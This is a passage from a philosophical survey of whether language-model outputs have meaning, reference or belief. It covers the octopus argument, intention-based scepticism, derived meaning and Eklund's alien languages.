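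The argument for the third position is that networks arrange the words of different languages so similarly that an algorithm can match the two arrangements and extract a bilingual dictionary without any sample translations. Søgaard concludes that the networks have learned more than inferential semantics. Whole vocabularies must also be less symmetrical than the four compass directions, or no algorithm could find the right match. But the algorithm matches words only with other words, so it would match Oscar's "water" with his twin's. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics, as opposed to a strong kind that would connect words with the world itself.

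Søgaard rejects the fifth position because it implies that one of two identical models could refer while the other did not, an implication that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Søgaard combines the two remaining positions, the third and fourth. Internal structure is the more natural source of reference for colour words, and chains of communication for proper names. The two sources can conflict. Everything Luke has read about Peano fits Gödel, but the chain behind the name leads to Peano. Kripke's cases suggest that the chain should determine what a name refers to. SmartCredit is a harder case. Its internal structure reflects the assessors' prejudice against one district, but the bankers' use of "high risk" leads back to people who are unlikely to repay.

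### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson approached meaning by asking how we understand other people. In a 1973 article, he described *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a translator or any shared words. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) identifies two requirements in Davidson's account. An interpretation must show how the parts of a sentence contribute to its meaning, and the interpreter must be able to check the interpretation against evidence, including the events that make sentences true.

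Suppose the speaker accepts the sentence "plu mira" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry. The interpreter could work out what the sentence means if she knew what the speaker believed, and vice versa, but at first she knows neither. If she follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly right, she will take "plu mira" to mean that it is raining. If the speaker accepts "plu nosta" when it snows, she may guess that "plu" means falling, and she can test the guess against other sentences containing "plu".

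A chatbot that answers questions coherently is easy to interpret in this way. Most of what it says using the word "Paris" is true if the word refers to Paris but false if it refers to Rome, so charity favours the first reading. But Davidson's interpreter can also see the rain that prompts the speaker's words, while a text-only chatbot responds only to text. If the only evidence is a set of sentences that are true on all four readings of the compass words, charity gives no reason to prefer one of those readings.

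The evidence an interpreter may use also matters. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson, who allowed only facts about behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts about a system. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a huge database of possible exchanges. An interpreter who considered only behaviour might credit it with beliefs, but one who followed Lewis could look inside and find the database. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally machines of this kind, since they produce text that does not occur in their training data.

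### From an answer to a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever also begin with behaviour. Their argument has three steps:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions. If someone asks for the capital of France, it tells them that it is Paris. If someone points out that Gareth Evans, and not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it acknowledges the mistake.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.
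3. ChatGPT is therefore a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Cappelen and Dever support by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They put our accuracy well above 99 per cent, since hardly anybody mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a mindless object. Vast numbers of people say that chatbots have answered them, even though they know they were talking to a machine. Cappelen and Dever deny that this is loose talk. Someone who calls a refrigerator angry will take it back when challenged, but someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it.

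They also think it is a mistake to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether ChatGPT fits it. Biologists could find frogs to study long before they knew about genetics or evolution.

But our success at detecting minds comes from a world in which only people could hold a conversation. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we are good only at detecting people, in which case our record would be a poor guide to other kinds of minds. They reply that readers attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This is weak support, because a story's author decides whether its creatures have minds.

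Cappelen and Dever claim only that a conversation with ChatGPT is strong evidence of understanding. They call this argument evidential and deny that they are functionalists. Functionalists hold that having a mind consists in having states with certain causal roles, so a system with the same causal organisation as a person but no mind would prove them wrong. Against Cappelen and Dever, they argue, thought experiments about such systems show only that the evidence could be misleading. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the possibility that he is innocent does not make it unreasonable to think him guilty.

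How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(good answers | understanding) / P(good answers | no understanding).

Suppose that a system with understanding would give good answers with probability 0.95. If only one in a thousand systems without understanding would do so, good answers are 950 times as likely with understanding as without it. If half of them would, good answers are less than twice as likely. Before language models, a system without understanding had almost no chance of giving good answers in a long conversation on any topic. But engineers trained these models on an enormous amount of human writing, and a sceptic will say that such training can produce good answers without understanding. More conversations with ChatGPT cannot settle this, since both sides expect good answers.

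### Hallucinations and grounding

Some critics reject the first step because language models sometimes produce nonsense. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered that Dave Yeates had done it at low tide in 1975, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. They then asked whether crossing the Channel on foot was possible, and ChatGPT answered that it was not.

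Cappelen and Dever reply that a wrong answer is still an answer. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. A critic might object that a model's mistakes are wilder than a child's, or that it fails at easier tasks. Cappelen and Dever suggest that some wild answers can be explained. For example, the question about the Channel presupposed that somebody had walked across, and ChatGPT may have had a strong compulsion to do as it was asked. They add that a task easy for us may not be easy for a system with a different history. People see a hollow mask of a face as bulging outwards because human vision developed among mostly convex objects, but we don't conclude that people cannot see.

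These replies succeed against the claim that mistakes prove the absence of a mind, and newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But if every bizarre answer can be excused as the product of an unfamiliar mind, it is hard to say which answers would count against the first step, and good answers are then weaker evidence for it.

Sceptics who appeal to symbol grounding argue that words refer only if they meet some condition, such as a connection with the world, and that ChatGPT's words do not meet it. Cappelen and Dever reply more directly here, arguing that because ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, its word "Paris" refers to Paris, and must therefore meet whatever condition reference requires. They are much more confident that the word refers than they are of any theory of reference, just as we all know, without having such a theory, that people can talk about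 Paris. Sceptics doubt that ChatGPT has told us anything, so they will not accept the argument's starting point.

This is a clear break with *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), which adapted theories of reference to explain how a machine's outputs could have content. Cappelen and Dever now treat the content of ChatGPT's answers as something we already know, which a metasemantic theory has to explain. They still favour externalism, but they now think ChatGPT's abilities support it. The new approach does not help Lucie, because SmartCredit produces a score and cannot discuss it, so nobody can observe it answering questions. To find out what makes her score of 550 about her credit, she would still need a theory of the older kind.

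### What looking inside can show

Cappelen and Dever also deny that researchers can discover a model's mental states just by examining the network. They argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker who builds sentences from remembered examples and rough shortcuts. Sometimes another part of her brain checks the results against the rules of grammar and corrects the shortcuts. She is following the rules, but a scan of the activity that produces a particular sentence would reveal only the shortcuts. The checking could even take place outside her head, in the community that corrects her.

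To show that it is not sufficient, they consider a unit in an image network that responds most strongly to a certain pattern of pixels. Researchers call the pattern a dog's snout. But the researchers supplied that label, and something must still make the unit's activity about snouts. Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever somebody thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, that person would not be thinking about Argentina.

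The first point shows only that researchers can miss a mental state that is there. Teleosemanticists would agree with the second, since they require a history of selection as well as a correlation. Neither point makes the inside of a network irrelevant, and Cappelen and Dever allow that findings about it could support conclusions about content if philosophers add further arguments. They have a particular reason to care about these findings because their own argument is about evidence. If researchers found Block's database inside a chatbot, that would be strong evidence against the first step.

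### Representations without settled beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein begin with the network's internal states. They take five conditions from leading theories of representation. Three are the information, use and selection that teleosemanticists look for. The other two are that a state should take part in sensible reasoning and belong to a structure that mirrors what it represents. They argue that language models have states that meet all five.

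One of their examples is a network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. Early in training, it memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method, which amounts to adding by moving round a circle, and it later lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. Testing only the sums it had trained on would not have revealed the change, because the network got those right at both stages.

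Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires. If a chatbot says that a shop closes at five when a question is worded one way and at six when it is worded another, neither belief explains both answers. They therefore ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Models' behavior in games suggests that they might have plans of the right kind, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not find the data decisive.

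Cappelen and Dever can point out that people are inconsistent too. But the second step of their argument infers knowledge from answers only if the system answers reliably. If ChatGPT's answers depend too much on how questions are worded, the argument doesn't establish that it has beliefs, even if it answers questions. Cappelen and Dever find it hard to take seriously the position that ChatGPT answers questions without knowledge, because its correct answers would then look like an unexplained fluke. Goldstein and Levinstein's work suggests an explanation, since internal representations could produce mostly correct answers even if they were too unstable to count as beliefs.

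Goldstein and Levinstein treat the meaning of the outputs as a separate question. They imagine someone who has beliefs and desires but knows no French, and who starts saying French sentences phonetically. One can wonder whether this person's sentences mean anything without doubting that the person has a mind.

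## The view that the outputs of language models mean nothing

Sceptics about AI hold that a language model has no thoughts to express and that its sentences mean nothing, however useful people find them. Somebody who recites French sentences phonetically, by contrast, has thoughts but may not be expressing any of them.

### Symbols without their meanings

The oldest argument for this view concerns computers in general. In 1980, John Searle imagined sitting in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes in the book and follows its rules to choose which shapes to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and he is doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied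 that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not know what any character meant.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrates with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, concerns the symbols rather than the person handling them. If Harnad is right that senses can connect symbols to what they stand for, a robot's symbols might have the meaning that those in Searle's room lack.

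In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this reasoning to language models. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable through which two English speakers, A and B, send each other messages from separate islands. The octopus learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one too, the octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear attacks A and A asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

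The story predicts that the octopus's answers will expose it. Today's chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and catapults, so the prediction has not held for them. But the claim about meaning was supposed to apply however good the answers were.

*Climbing towards NLU* uses "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings. Developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings, on whether programs run correctly, and often on images, so the argument as stated covers base models but not most of the systems people use. Defenders could extend it to these systems by saying that ratings and images are only more numbers, but they would then have to accept that no input can connect a symbol with the world, even for people, whose eyes and ears send the brain only nerve signals.

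Even for base models, the argument depends on the premise that syntax, the arrangement of forms, is not enough for meaning. Søgaard points out that this is an empirical claim that may be false. Externalists answer more specifically that the word "coconut" came down the cable because A and B were talking about coconuts. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence about him, the octopus's word may refer to coconuts too, although the octopus could not recognise one.

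This reply succeeds against the argument that form alone does not determine reference, so text cannot supply it. The octopus receives forms with a history, and that history can determine what they refer to. But *Climbing towards NLU* also defines meaning as the relation between a form and what somebody intends to communicate with it. On that definition, the octopus's messages may still lack meaning because it may not intend to communicate anything about coconuts, and seeing one would not be enough to give it that intention.

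### The argument from intention

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their whole case on intentions:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore, their outputs have no meaning.

They support the first premise with examples of ambiguous sentences. In one, Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she is talking about that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what Sita said to be false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though every listener had good reason to choose the other meaning.

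Many sentences without ambiguous words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being, so whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on the comparison the speaker has in mind.

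Hattangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. A string of letters means nothing by itself, and it could mean something in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning within a community, but a speaker has to be following one set of conventions and not another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the luggage space of a car. Speakers cannot mean whatever they like, because they need some reason to expect their listeners to understand. But Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that without any intention, nothing connects the string with one set of conventions.

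This may seem to demand too much of small children, who use words well without having the concept of a convention. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that the attitudes can be implicit. A child implicitly believes that "dog" means dogs if she has a concept that corresponds to the word and reflects what the word contributes to the truth of sentences. She implicitly intends to say that the dog is asleep if her thought that it is asleep explains why she says so.

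### Whether models have the right attitudes

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these implicit attitudes. Engineers split text into tokens, which often do not match words, and each token gets the same number whatever it means, so a model receives the same input for "bat" the animal and "bat" the equipment. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and it receives no indication that its numbers stand for language. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, and this belief leads to her answer, whereas a model calculates how probable each possible next token is and picks one, partly at random.

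The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step, before the network's layers revise each token's vector to fit its context. "Bat" can therefore have different vectors in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, but so can the activity in Sita's brain. Their own account of implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to words and vary systematically with what the words mean. Only experiments on trained models, rather than a description of how engineers split up and predict text, can show whether the models have such units.

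### Why deference and conceptual role do not help

According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, a language model would need intentions of its own even to borrow reference from other speakers. They accept that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but they follow Kripke in requiring an intention to defer. They add that deferring to a whole community would not settle what "bat" means, since English speakers use the word in both ways. Deferring to a particular speaker can settle it. If Sita overhears the remark about the window and reports that someone said a bat was stuck there, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported.

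Names raise a similar problem for Cappelen and Dever's idea that an output is about the dominant source of the information behind it. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model learned about the name, the model's output will refer to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. The objection works if only training data counts as a source of information. But the second man's financial records are in the prompt and are the dominant source of the output about him, so a version of the theory that also counts the prompt correctly implies that the output refers to him.

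Conceptual role seems most promising for words like "and". Someone who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". Hattangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow this pattern, but point out that a simple electrical component does too. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. The numbers may stand for high and low voltage, in which case the component has nothing to do with truth. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same component computes "or". The pattern amounts to "and" only if the items it connects are already claims that can be true or false.

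This is a good objection to the idea that role alone gives a model's words their meaning. It does not count against theories that combine role with borrowed reference, because on those theories the sentences on either side of "and" are already claims about the world.

### Meaning by pretence

If the outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call *ersatz meaning*. If Sita finds that an ant's trail spells out the sentence about the bat, she will automatically read it as about an animal or a piece of equipment. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though she will admit that the trail itself means nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye think people do the same with chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, they take "bats" to mean the animals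 because that makes the answer relevant and informative. Hattangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing whichever interpretation is likely to teach us the most. Cappelen and Dever used almost the same principle in 2021 to determine what an output really means, but Hattangadi and Schoubye use it only to guide a useful pretence.

The pretence account explains how outputs can be useful even if they mean nothing, but their usefulness could also be explained by their having derived meaning, as a photocopy does. Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful because they preserve what an author meant, but deny that models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights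 as one trained on ours, and produce the same outputs. They conclude, against Lederman and Mahowald, that models are sensitive to the statistics of text and not to whether it is intelligible.

But people who speak English* can understand texts written in it, so the example changes what the training text means without making it unintelligible. A photocopier in that community would also print the same marks, and its copies would mean something different there. Defenders of derived meaning can say the same about the model's sentences.

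The hard case is still a new sentence that no author intended, and people can produce those too. Suppose a tourist has torn the translations out of an Italian phrasebook that shows which phrases fit together. She reads out a combination that nobody has used before, which happens to mean that the blue museum is closed on Tuesdays. She does not mean anything by it, since she has no belief about what it means and no thought to express. Yet it is natural to say that the sentence means something in Italian, and that it is false if the museum is open on Tuesdays. On Hattangadi and Schoubye's view, Italian listeners would only be pretending that it had a meaning. That is hard to accept when she took every part of it from Italian and combined the parts by Italian rules.

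Millière and Buckner report that Jessica Pepp also appeals to involuntary reference and to children's speech when she argues that reference can be passed on mechanically. The argument from intention therefore does not establish its full conclusion. If nothing in a conversation settles which kind of bat a chatbot's sentence is about, the sentence may not be about either kind in particular. But it still has two possible meanings in English, so it is not meaningless in the way that a random string of letters is.

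### Whether statistics explain it all

A system can produce a meaningful sentence without understanding it. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that language models lack understanding because the meanings of their states do not explain what they do. Titus calls the requirement that meanings explain behaviour the Functioning Criterion. A system can meet it even if physical or mathematical properties cause everything that happens inside it, as they do in any computer, provided that a description in terms of meaning best explains its behaviour.

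One of Titus's examples is Word2Vec, a program from 2013 that represents each word as a vector based on the words that occur near it. It can complete analogies by arithmetic. To find the word that is to "Cambodia" as "Swiss" is to "Switzerland", researchers solve

vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − *x*

and look for the word whose vector is closest to *x*. One version of the program got 55 per cent of questions about meaning right, such as which word is to "grandson" as "sister" is to "brother". Titus argues that nothing in the program needs to represent nationality. "Switzerland" and "Swiss" occur in text in ways that differ much as "Cambodia" and "Cambodian" do, and this is enough to explain the answer.

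In another example, from psychology, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found that programs like Word2Vec favour the same answer, and suggested that people may make such judgements in a similar way. Titus replies that the programs favour it simply because the description contains words that often occur near "feminist". People who make the mistake are judging how typical Linda is of feminists, which requires some idea of what makes a person a feminist.

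Someone could respond that understanding words is just keeping track of how they occur together. Titus thinks this gets human understanding wrong, since a person who associates tables with chairs has noticed the furniture as well as the words.

Titus does not think that post-training changes this conclusion either. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but nearly all of the gain came from replacing false answers with evasive ones, such as "I have no comment". Titus's reading of the evidence was reasonable in 2023, but it concerns one early model, and developers have since trained models on tasks where evasive answers get no reward.

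The main weakness of Titus's argument is that "statistics" describes what a model learned from and leaves open what it learned. The network that learned clock arithmetic was sensitive to patterns in its training data both before and after it found a general method, so that sensitivity does not explain why it could do new sums only after finding the method. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which a model got the verb wrong after researchers erased from its activations the information about whether a noun was singular or plural. These experiments concern grammar rather than what words are about, so they do not meet Titus's criterion, but they show that researchers can find out which internal states explain a model's behaviour.

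Titus accepts that such research could change the conclusion, but it would have to show that states representing what words mean explain a model's behaviour better than states that only track how words occur together. The argument is therefore about who has to provide evidence. Even if Titus is right about understanding, the outputs may have meaning, since a printed timetable has meaning without meeting the Functioning Criterion.

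### Using meaning that people have already supplied

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. In their view, people have already connected words with the world by perceiving, acting and giving each other reasons. Models exploit the patterns this leaves in text, and readers then interpret the outputs as claims about the world.

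They set this out using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the relations between them. For a person in situation *h*, who wants to know something, they compare two sets of propositions. *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) contains what the person could learn by consulting and interpreting reliable texts. *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) contains what the person would take a model's answers to be claiming. The model is reliable in that situation if

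*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

which means that it adds nothing the texts do not support. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes although it leaves out water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. By this standard, a customer-service chatbot also fails if it correctly answers a question about programming, because its company's documents do not cover the subject.

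This gives a clear definition of one kind of reliability, but the mathematics does not show that models lack meaning. In the diagram, only people have a direct relation to the world, and people take the step from output to proposition. Floridi and his colleagues build these features into the diagram and defend them with separate arguments. For example, they say that cameras and robot bodies do not help because the system still processes representations of what its sensors detect. Cappelen and Dever reply that people's contact with the world also passes through their sense organs. If contact through an intermediary is enough for people, the objection to robots must rest on something else, such as conscious experience.

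Floridi and colleagues also point out that models cannot take responsibility for what they write or defend it with reasons. A two-year-old who points and says "dog" can do neither, yet her word is about the dog. They could answer that her word has meaning because she has seen dogs, but then its meaning comes from perception, and responsibility is not necessary for meaning.

Their central claim is more modest than Hattangadi and Schoubye's. They accept that a model inherits structure from people's use of language, and that its outputs may be grounded, though not by the model. Someone who thinks the outputs have derived meaning can agree with most of this.

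### Original and derived meaning

Searle used three remarks about thirst to illustrate the difference between original and derived meaning. "I am thirsty" reports a real desire to drink, which has what Searle called intrinsic intentionality, or original meaning. "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but it derives that meaning from how French speakers use it. Emma Borg applies the distinction to language models, holding that their outputs are meaningful but that the models lack original intentionality and so perhaps do not understand or think.

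Admitting that the outputs' meaning is derived concedes part of the sceptic's case, because derived meaning does not show that the model means anything by its words, has beliefs or makes assertions. But outputs with derived meaning are not meaningless, and they can still be true or false. This matters to people who rely on them. Lucie can argue that her score is false if it has derived meaning, but if it means nothing, she can object only to what the bank reads into it.

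Cappelen and Dever do not want to make that concession, and argue that much human thought has derived meaning too. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned a language in which people already talked about quarks. Even the beliefs she bases on her senses get their content from something outside her, because evolution shaped her senses to represent certain things. They argue that if this dependence does not stop Alex from having beliefs, a similar dependence should not stop a language model from having them.

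The example of quarks is convincing because Alex relies on other people's words, as a model does. The argument about evolution is weaker. Meaning is derived when it comes from something else that already has meaning, as the French sentence's does. Evolution has no thoughts or words to pass on, so if it gave Alex's senses their content, that content is original even though its source lies outside her. By the same reasoning, if teleosemantics is right and training against an automatic check selected some of a model's internal states for the information they carry, those states may have original content, even if the model's words get their meaning from us.

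## The view that machines may have contents humans lack

If training can give a machine's internal states content of their own, that content need not match anything people have words for. *Alien content* is content that humans do not or cannot express. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have such content, and that people could find ways to deal with it even though they could not translate it. They distinguish alien content from alien metasemantics, in which a machine comes to have content in a strange way, because the content itself might still be ordinary.

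### An unnamed cause, an unreadable map and English words

Engineers build most AI systems to answer questions that people have already put into words. A doctor wants a scan classifier's output to mean that a tumour is malignant, and a bank wants SmartCredit's to mean that Lucie is high risk. Other uses may need contents that humans lack. In Cappelen and Dever's main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, economic figures, crime reports, social media posts and GPS records of traffic. The system singles out one factor as crucial and points to some instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a known parasite, or a disease that lacks a name only because nobody has noticed it. But it could also cut across categories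 such as disease and violence, so that no human word or phrase picks it out.

Even then, people would know roughly what sort of content they were missing. The system sorts things by whether they have the factor, so its content is that of a *predicate*, an expression such as "is red" that attributes a property to something. People might learn the new predicate from enough examples, or find a familiar category that comes close.

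In another example, an AI system makes maps and is free to redesign its own methods. Ordinary maps already differ from sentences because they don't need names, predicates or words such as "not" and "every". The system might start using projections and geometries that seem less and less natural to us, and mix distances with dates and political relations. The meaning of each symbol might depend on all the others. Cappelen and Dever think the system could end up making maps that nobody could read or even recognise as maps.

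A system that uses familiar words could still have contents that humans lack. GPT-3 wrote English sentences, but it could have used them to express something other than what they mean in English. Its contents might even have lacked truth conditions, the conditions under which a sentence is true. For example, "Lucie is high risk" might have worked as a constraint on a set of probabilities rather than a claim about Lucie.

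This seems to conflict with *Going Whole Hog*, in which Cappelen and Dever take it as obvious that ChatGPT tells us that Paris is the capital of France. They suggest that a system like ChatGPT might have alien contents as well as familiar ones, and they allow that in some circumstances it might stop being obvious what a system means by its English words.

The theories of content discussed so far make the GPT-3 example less likely than the example of the falling lifespans. If a language model borrows reference from human writers, its word "Paris" refers to Paris whatever happens inside the network. Teleosemantics, on the other hand, explains how a system could have a predicate that we lack, because training can select a state because it carries information that people have no word for. Alien content is therefore more likely in a network's internal states than in the text it writes, and researchers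 have begun to look for unfamiliar concepts in those states.

### "Grue" and stranger cases

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems really use language, and sorts Cappelen and Dever's examples by how far they depart from human languages. The factor behind the falling lifespans resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. If that time is the start of 2050, a green emerald in a museum today is grue. A blue sapphire first dug up in 2060 is also grue, but a green emerald first dug up beside it is not. "Grue" seems to combine two different properties. Some predicates of this kind might be too strange for people to learn in practice.

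In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) does not count such predicates as alien. On this account, one language is alien relative to another only if its meanings differ in structure because it has kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. "Grue" combines with names and with words such as "not" exactly as "green" does, so adding it to a language adds a predicate but leaves the structure unchanged. Even a language with a very odd grammar may not qualify. Jorge Luis Borges imagined people who say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" where we say that the moon rose above the river. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund points out that this language still uses a familiar category, the verb.

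The map-maker suggests a language that would pass the test, because its expressions might belong to unfamiliar logical categories. These expressions would neither refer to objects nor attribute properties to them, but they might still combine into something true or false.

A language whose sentences had no truth conditions would depart further from ours. Some philosophers already hold that moral statements express attitudes and have no truth conditions, so Eklund does not find their absence very strange in itself. It would be much stranger if a language's sentences described the world, as "snow is white" does, but had no truth conditions.

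### Whether such languages are possible

Some philosophers have written as if no such language could exist. Davidson held that nobody can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication. David Lewis held that a theory of meaning must deal with truth conditions. He also thought that a community uses a language if, by convention, its members try to say only what is true in that language and trust each other to do so. Eklund replies that these claims rest on the languages we know. In another community, something else might have the central role that truth has in ours. If it were provability, speakers would try to say only what they could prove, and a theory of their language would state what counted as a proof of each sentence.

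It is harder to give a convincing example of unfamiliar logical categories. Agustín Rayo describes a language whose symbols all belong to one category. Each string of symbols corresponds to a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, and is true if the actual world is in the set. The symbols don't refer to objects or attribute properties. Eklund compares these strings to coordinates, which fix a position only when taken together.

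It is easy to pair strings with sets of possible worlds, so the pairing in this example may not show that the strings represent anything. The language may also be less alien than it looks. Peter Sullivan, discussing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, suggested that an alien thought might consist entirely of expressions of the same type. But suppose a community adopted the convention that two names side by side mean that their bearers are identical. "Socrates Plato" would then mean that Socrates is Plato. Under another convention, "mortal senile wise" would mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. English can express both contents, so only the grammar of these languages would be strange.

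Eklund describes three ways to decide such cases. A *superficialist* holds that a match with sets of possible worlds is enough for representation, and that surface differences are enough to make a language alien. A *metaphysics-first* approach starts from what propositions are. If every simple proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, no language can express anything with an alien structure. A *cognition-first* approach starts from how the users of a language think. If they write "ab" but think that a stands in some relation to b, their language only looks alien, whereas it really is alien if their thoughts have the same bare form as their writing.

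Eklund believes that alien languages are possible because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing, not because of any example. Mahant (2025) reports in *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, that Eklund also thinks it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among those we find familiar. This is a good reply to anyone who only generalises from human languages. It is weaker as an argument that alien languages are possible, because it assumes that predication and truth conditions are not essential to describing the world. If they are essential, it is no miracle that every language has them, just as it is no miracle that every triangle has three sides.

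The book also argues that maps may express the same kind of content as sentences. A church symbol on a map can mean that a church stands at that place, so maps and sentences may differ only in their vehicle. Strange-looking maps are therefore poor evidence of alien content. But Mahant points out that if very different marks can express familiar contents, then familiar English sentences might express alien ones. Because people can observe only the marks, Mahant suggests that we may need to study the conventions and cognitive capacities of whoever uses them to find out what they express.

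### Why AI systems might use alien languages

Eklund takes the possibility seriously for AI because of work in linguistics. Gabe Dupre follows Noam Chomsky in holding that people acquire language largely through inborn structures specific to language. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, uses general learning mechanisms instead. Its goal is also to reproduce what people say and write, whereas linguists in Chomsky's tradition want to discover the system of rules that partly explains it. If Dupre is right, a model may produce the same sentences as people without giving them the same structure. Its sentences would then be the reverse of "mortal senile wise", because they would look familiar but have an alien structure.

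Eklund presents this as speculation and gives a strong reason to doubt it. A system with only general learning abilities could still learn English with exactly the structure English has. Dupre's starting point is also controversial, because some of Chomsky's opponents take the success of language models as evidence that learning a language doesn't require inborn linguistic structures.

The argument is stronger for a language that an AI system develops for itself. Nothing would push the system towards human grammar, and Eklund sees no reason to assume that its language would have a similar grammar. For instance, two robots that learned to work together by exchanging vectors would not need nouns or verbs. But their language might be only superficially strange. If a vector reliably made one robot fetch the red box, it might mean just what "fetch the red box" means.

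### Defining alien languages by how their users think

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that no language is alien in Eklund's sense, and that "alien" should be defined in terms of cognitive capacities instead of linguistic ones. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our categories. A human listener can introduce a new word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg". Human language can then represent the same thing. Richardson calls this strategy piggybacking.

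Eklund answers that F might refer to the same thing as the angels' word without representing it in the same way. "Socrates is wise" displays the structure of an object having a property. If somebody uses the letter "A" to mean the same as that sentence, the letter is true in the same circumstances but does not display this structure. F would likewise fail to display whatever structure the angels' word does.

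Richardson replies that the letter F can display the structure if people read it in the right way. Its crossbar could stand for Socrates, the rest of the letter for being wise, and the join between them for his having that property. People could also stipulate that F has the same logical form as "flurg", where logical form is the underlying structure that an expression contributes to a sentence. Richardson admits that such a stipulation may never succeed in practice, but it is not clear what would make it impossible in principle.

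This part of the argument is unconvincing. The reading of "A" works because we already understand "Socrates is wise" and can say which part of the letter goes with which part of the claim, but nobody can do that for "flurg". Even if the stipulation succeeded, Eklund could say that it had added an alien element to our language, not that our language could represent the structure all along.

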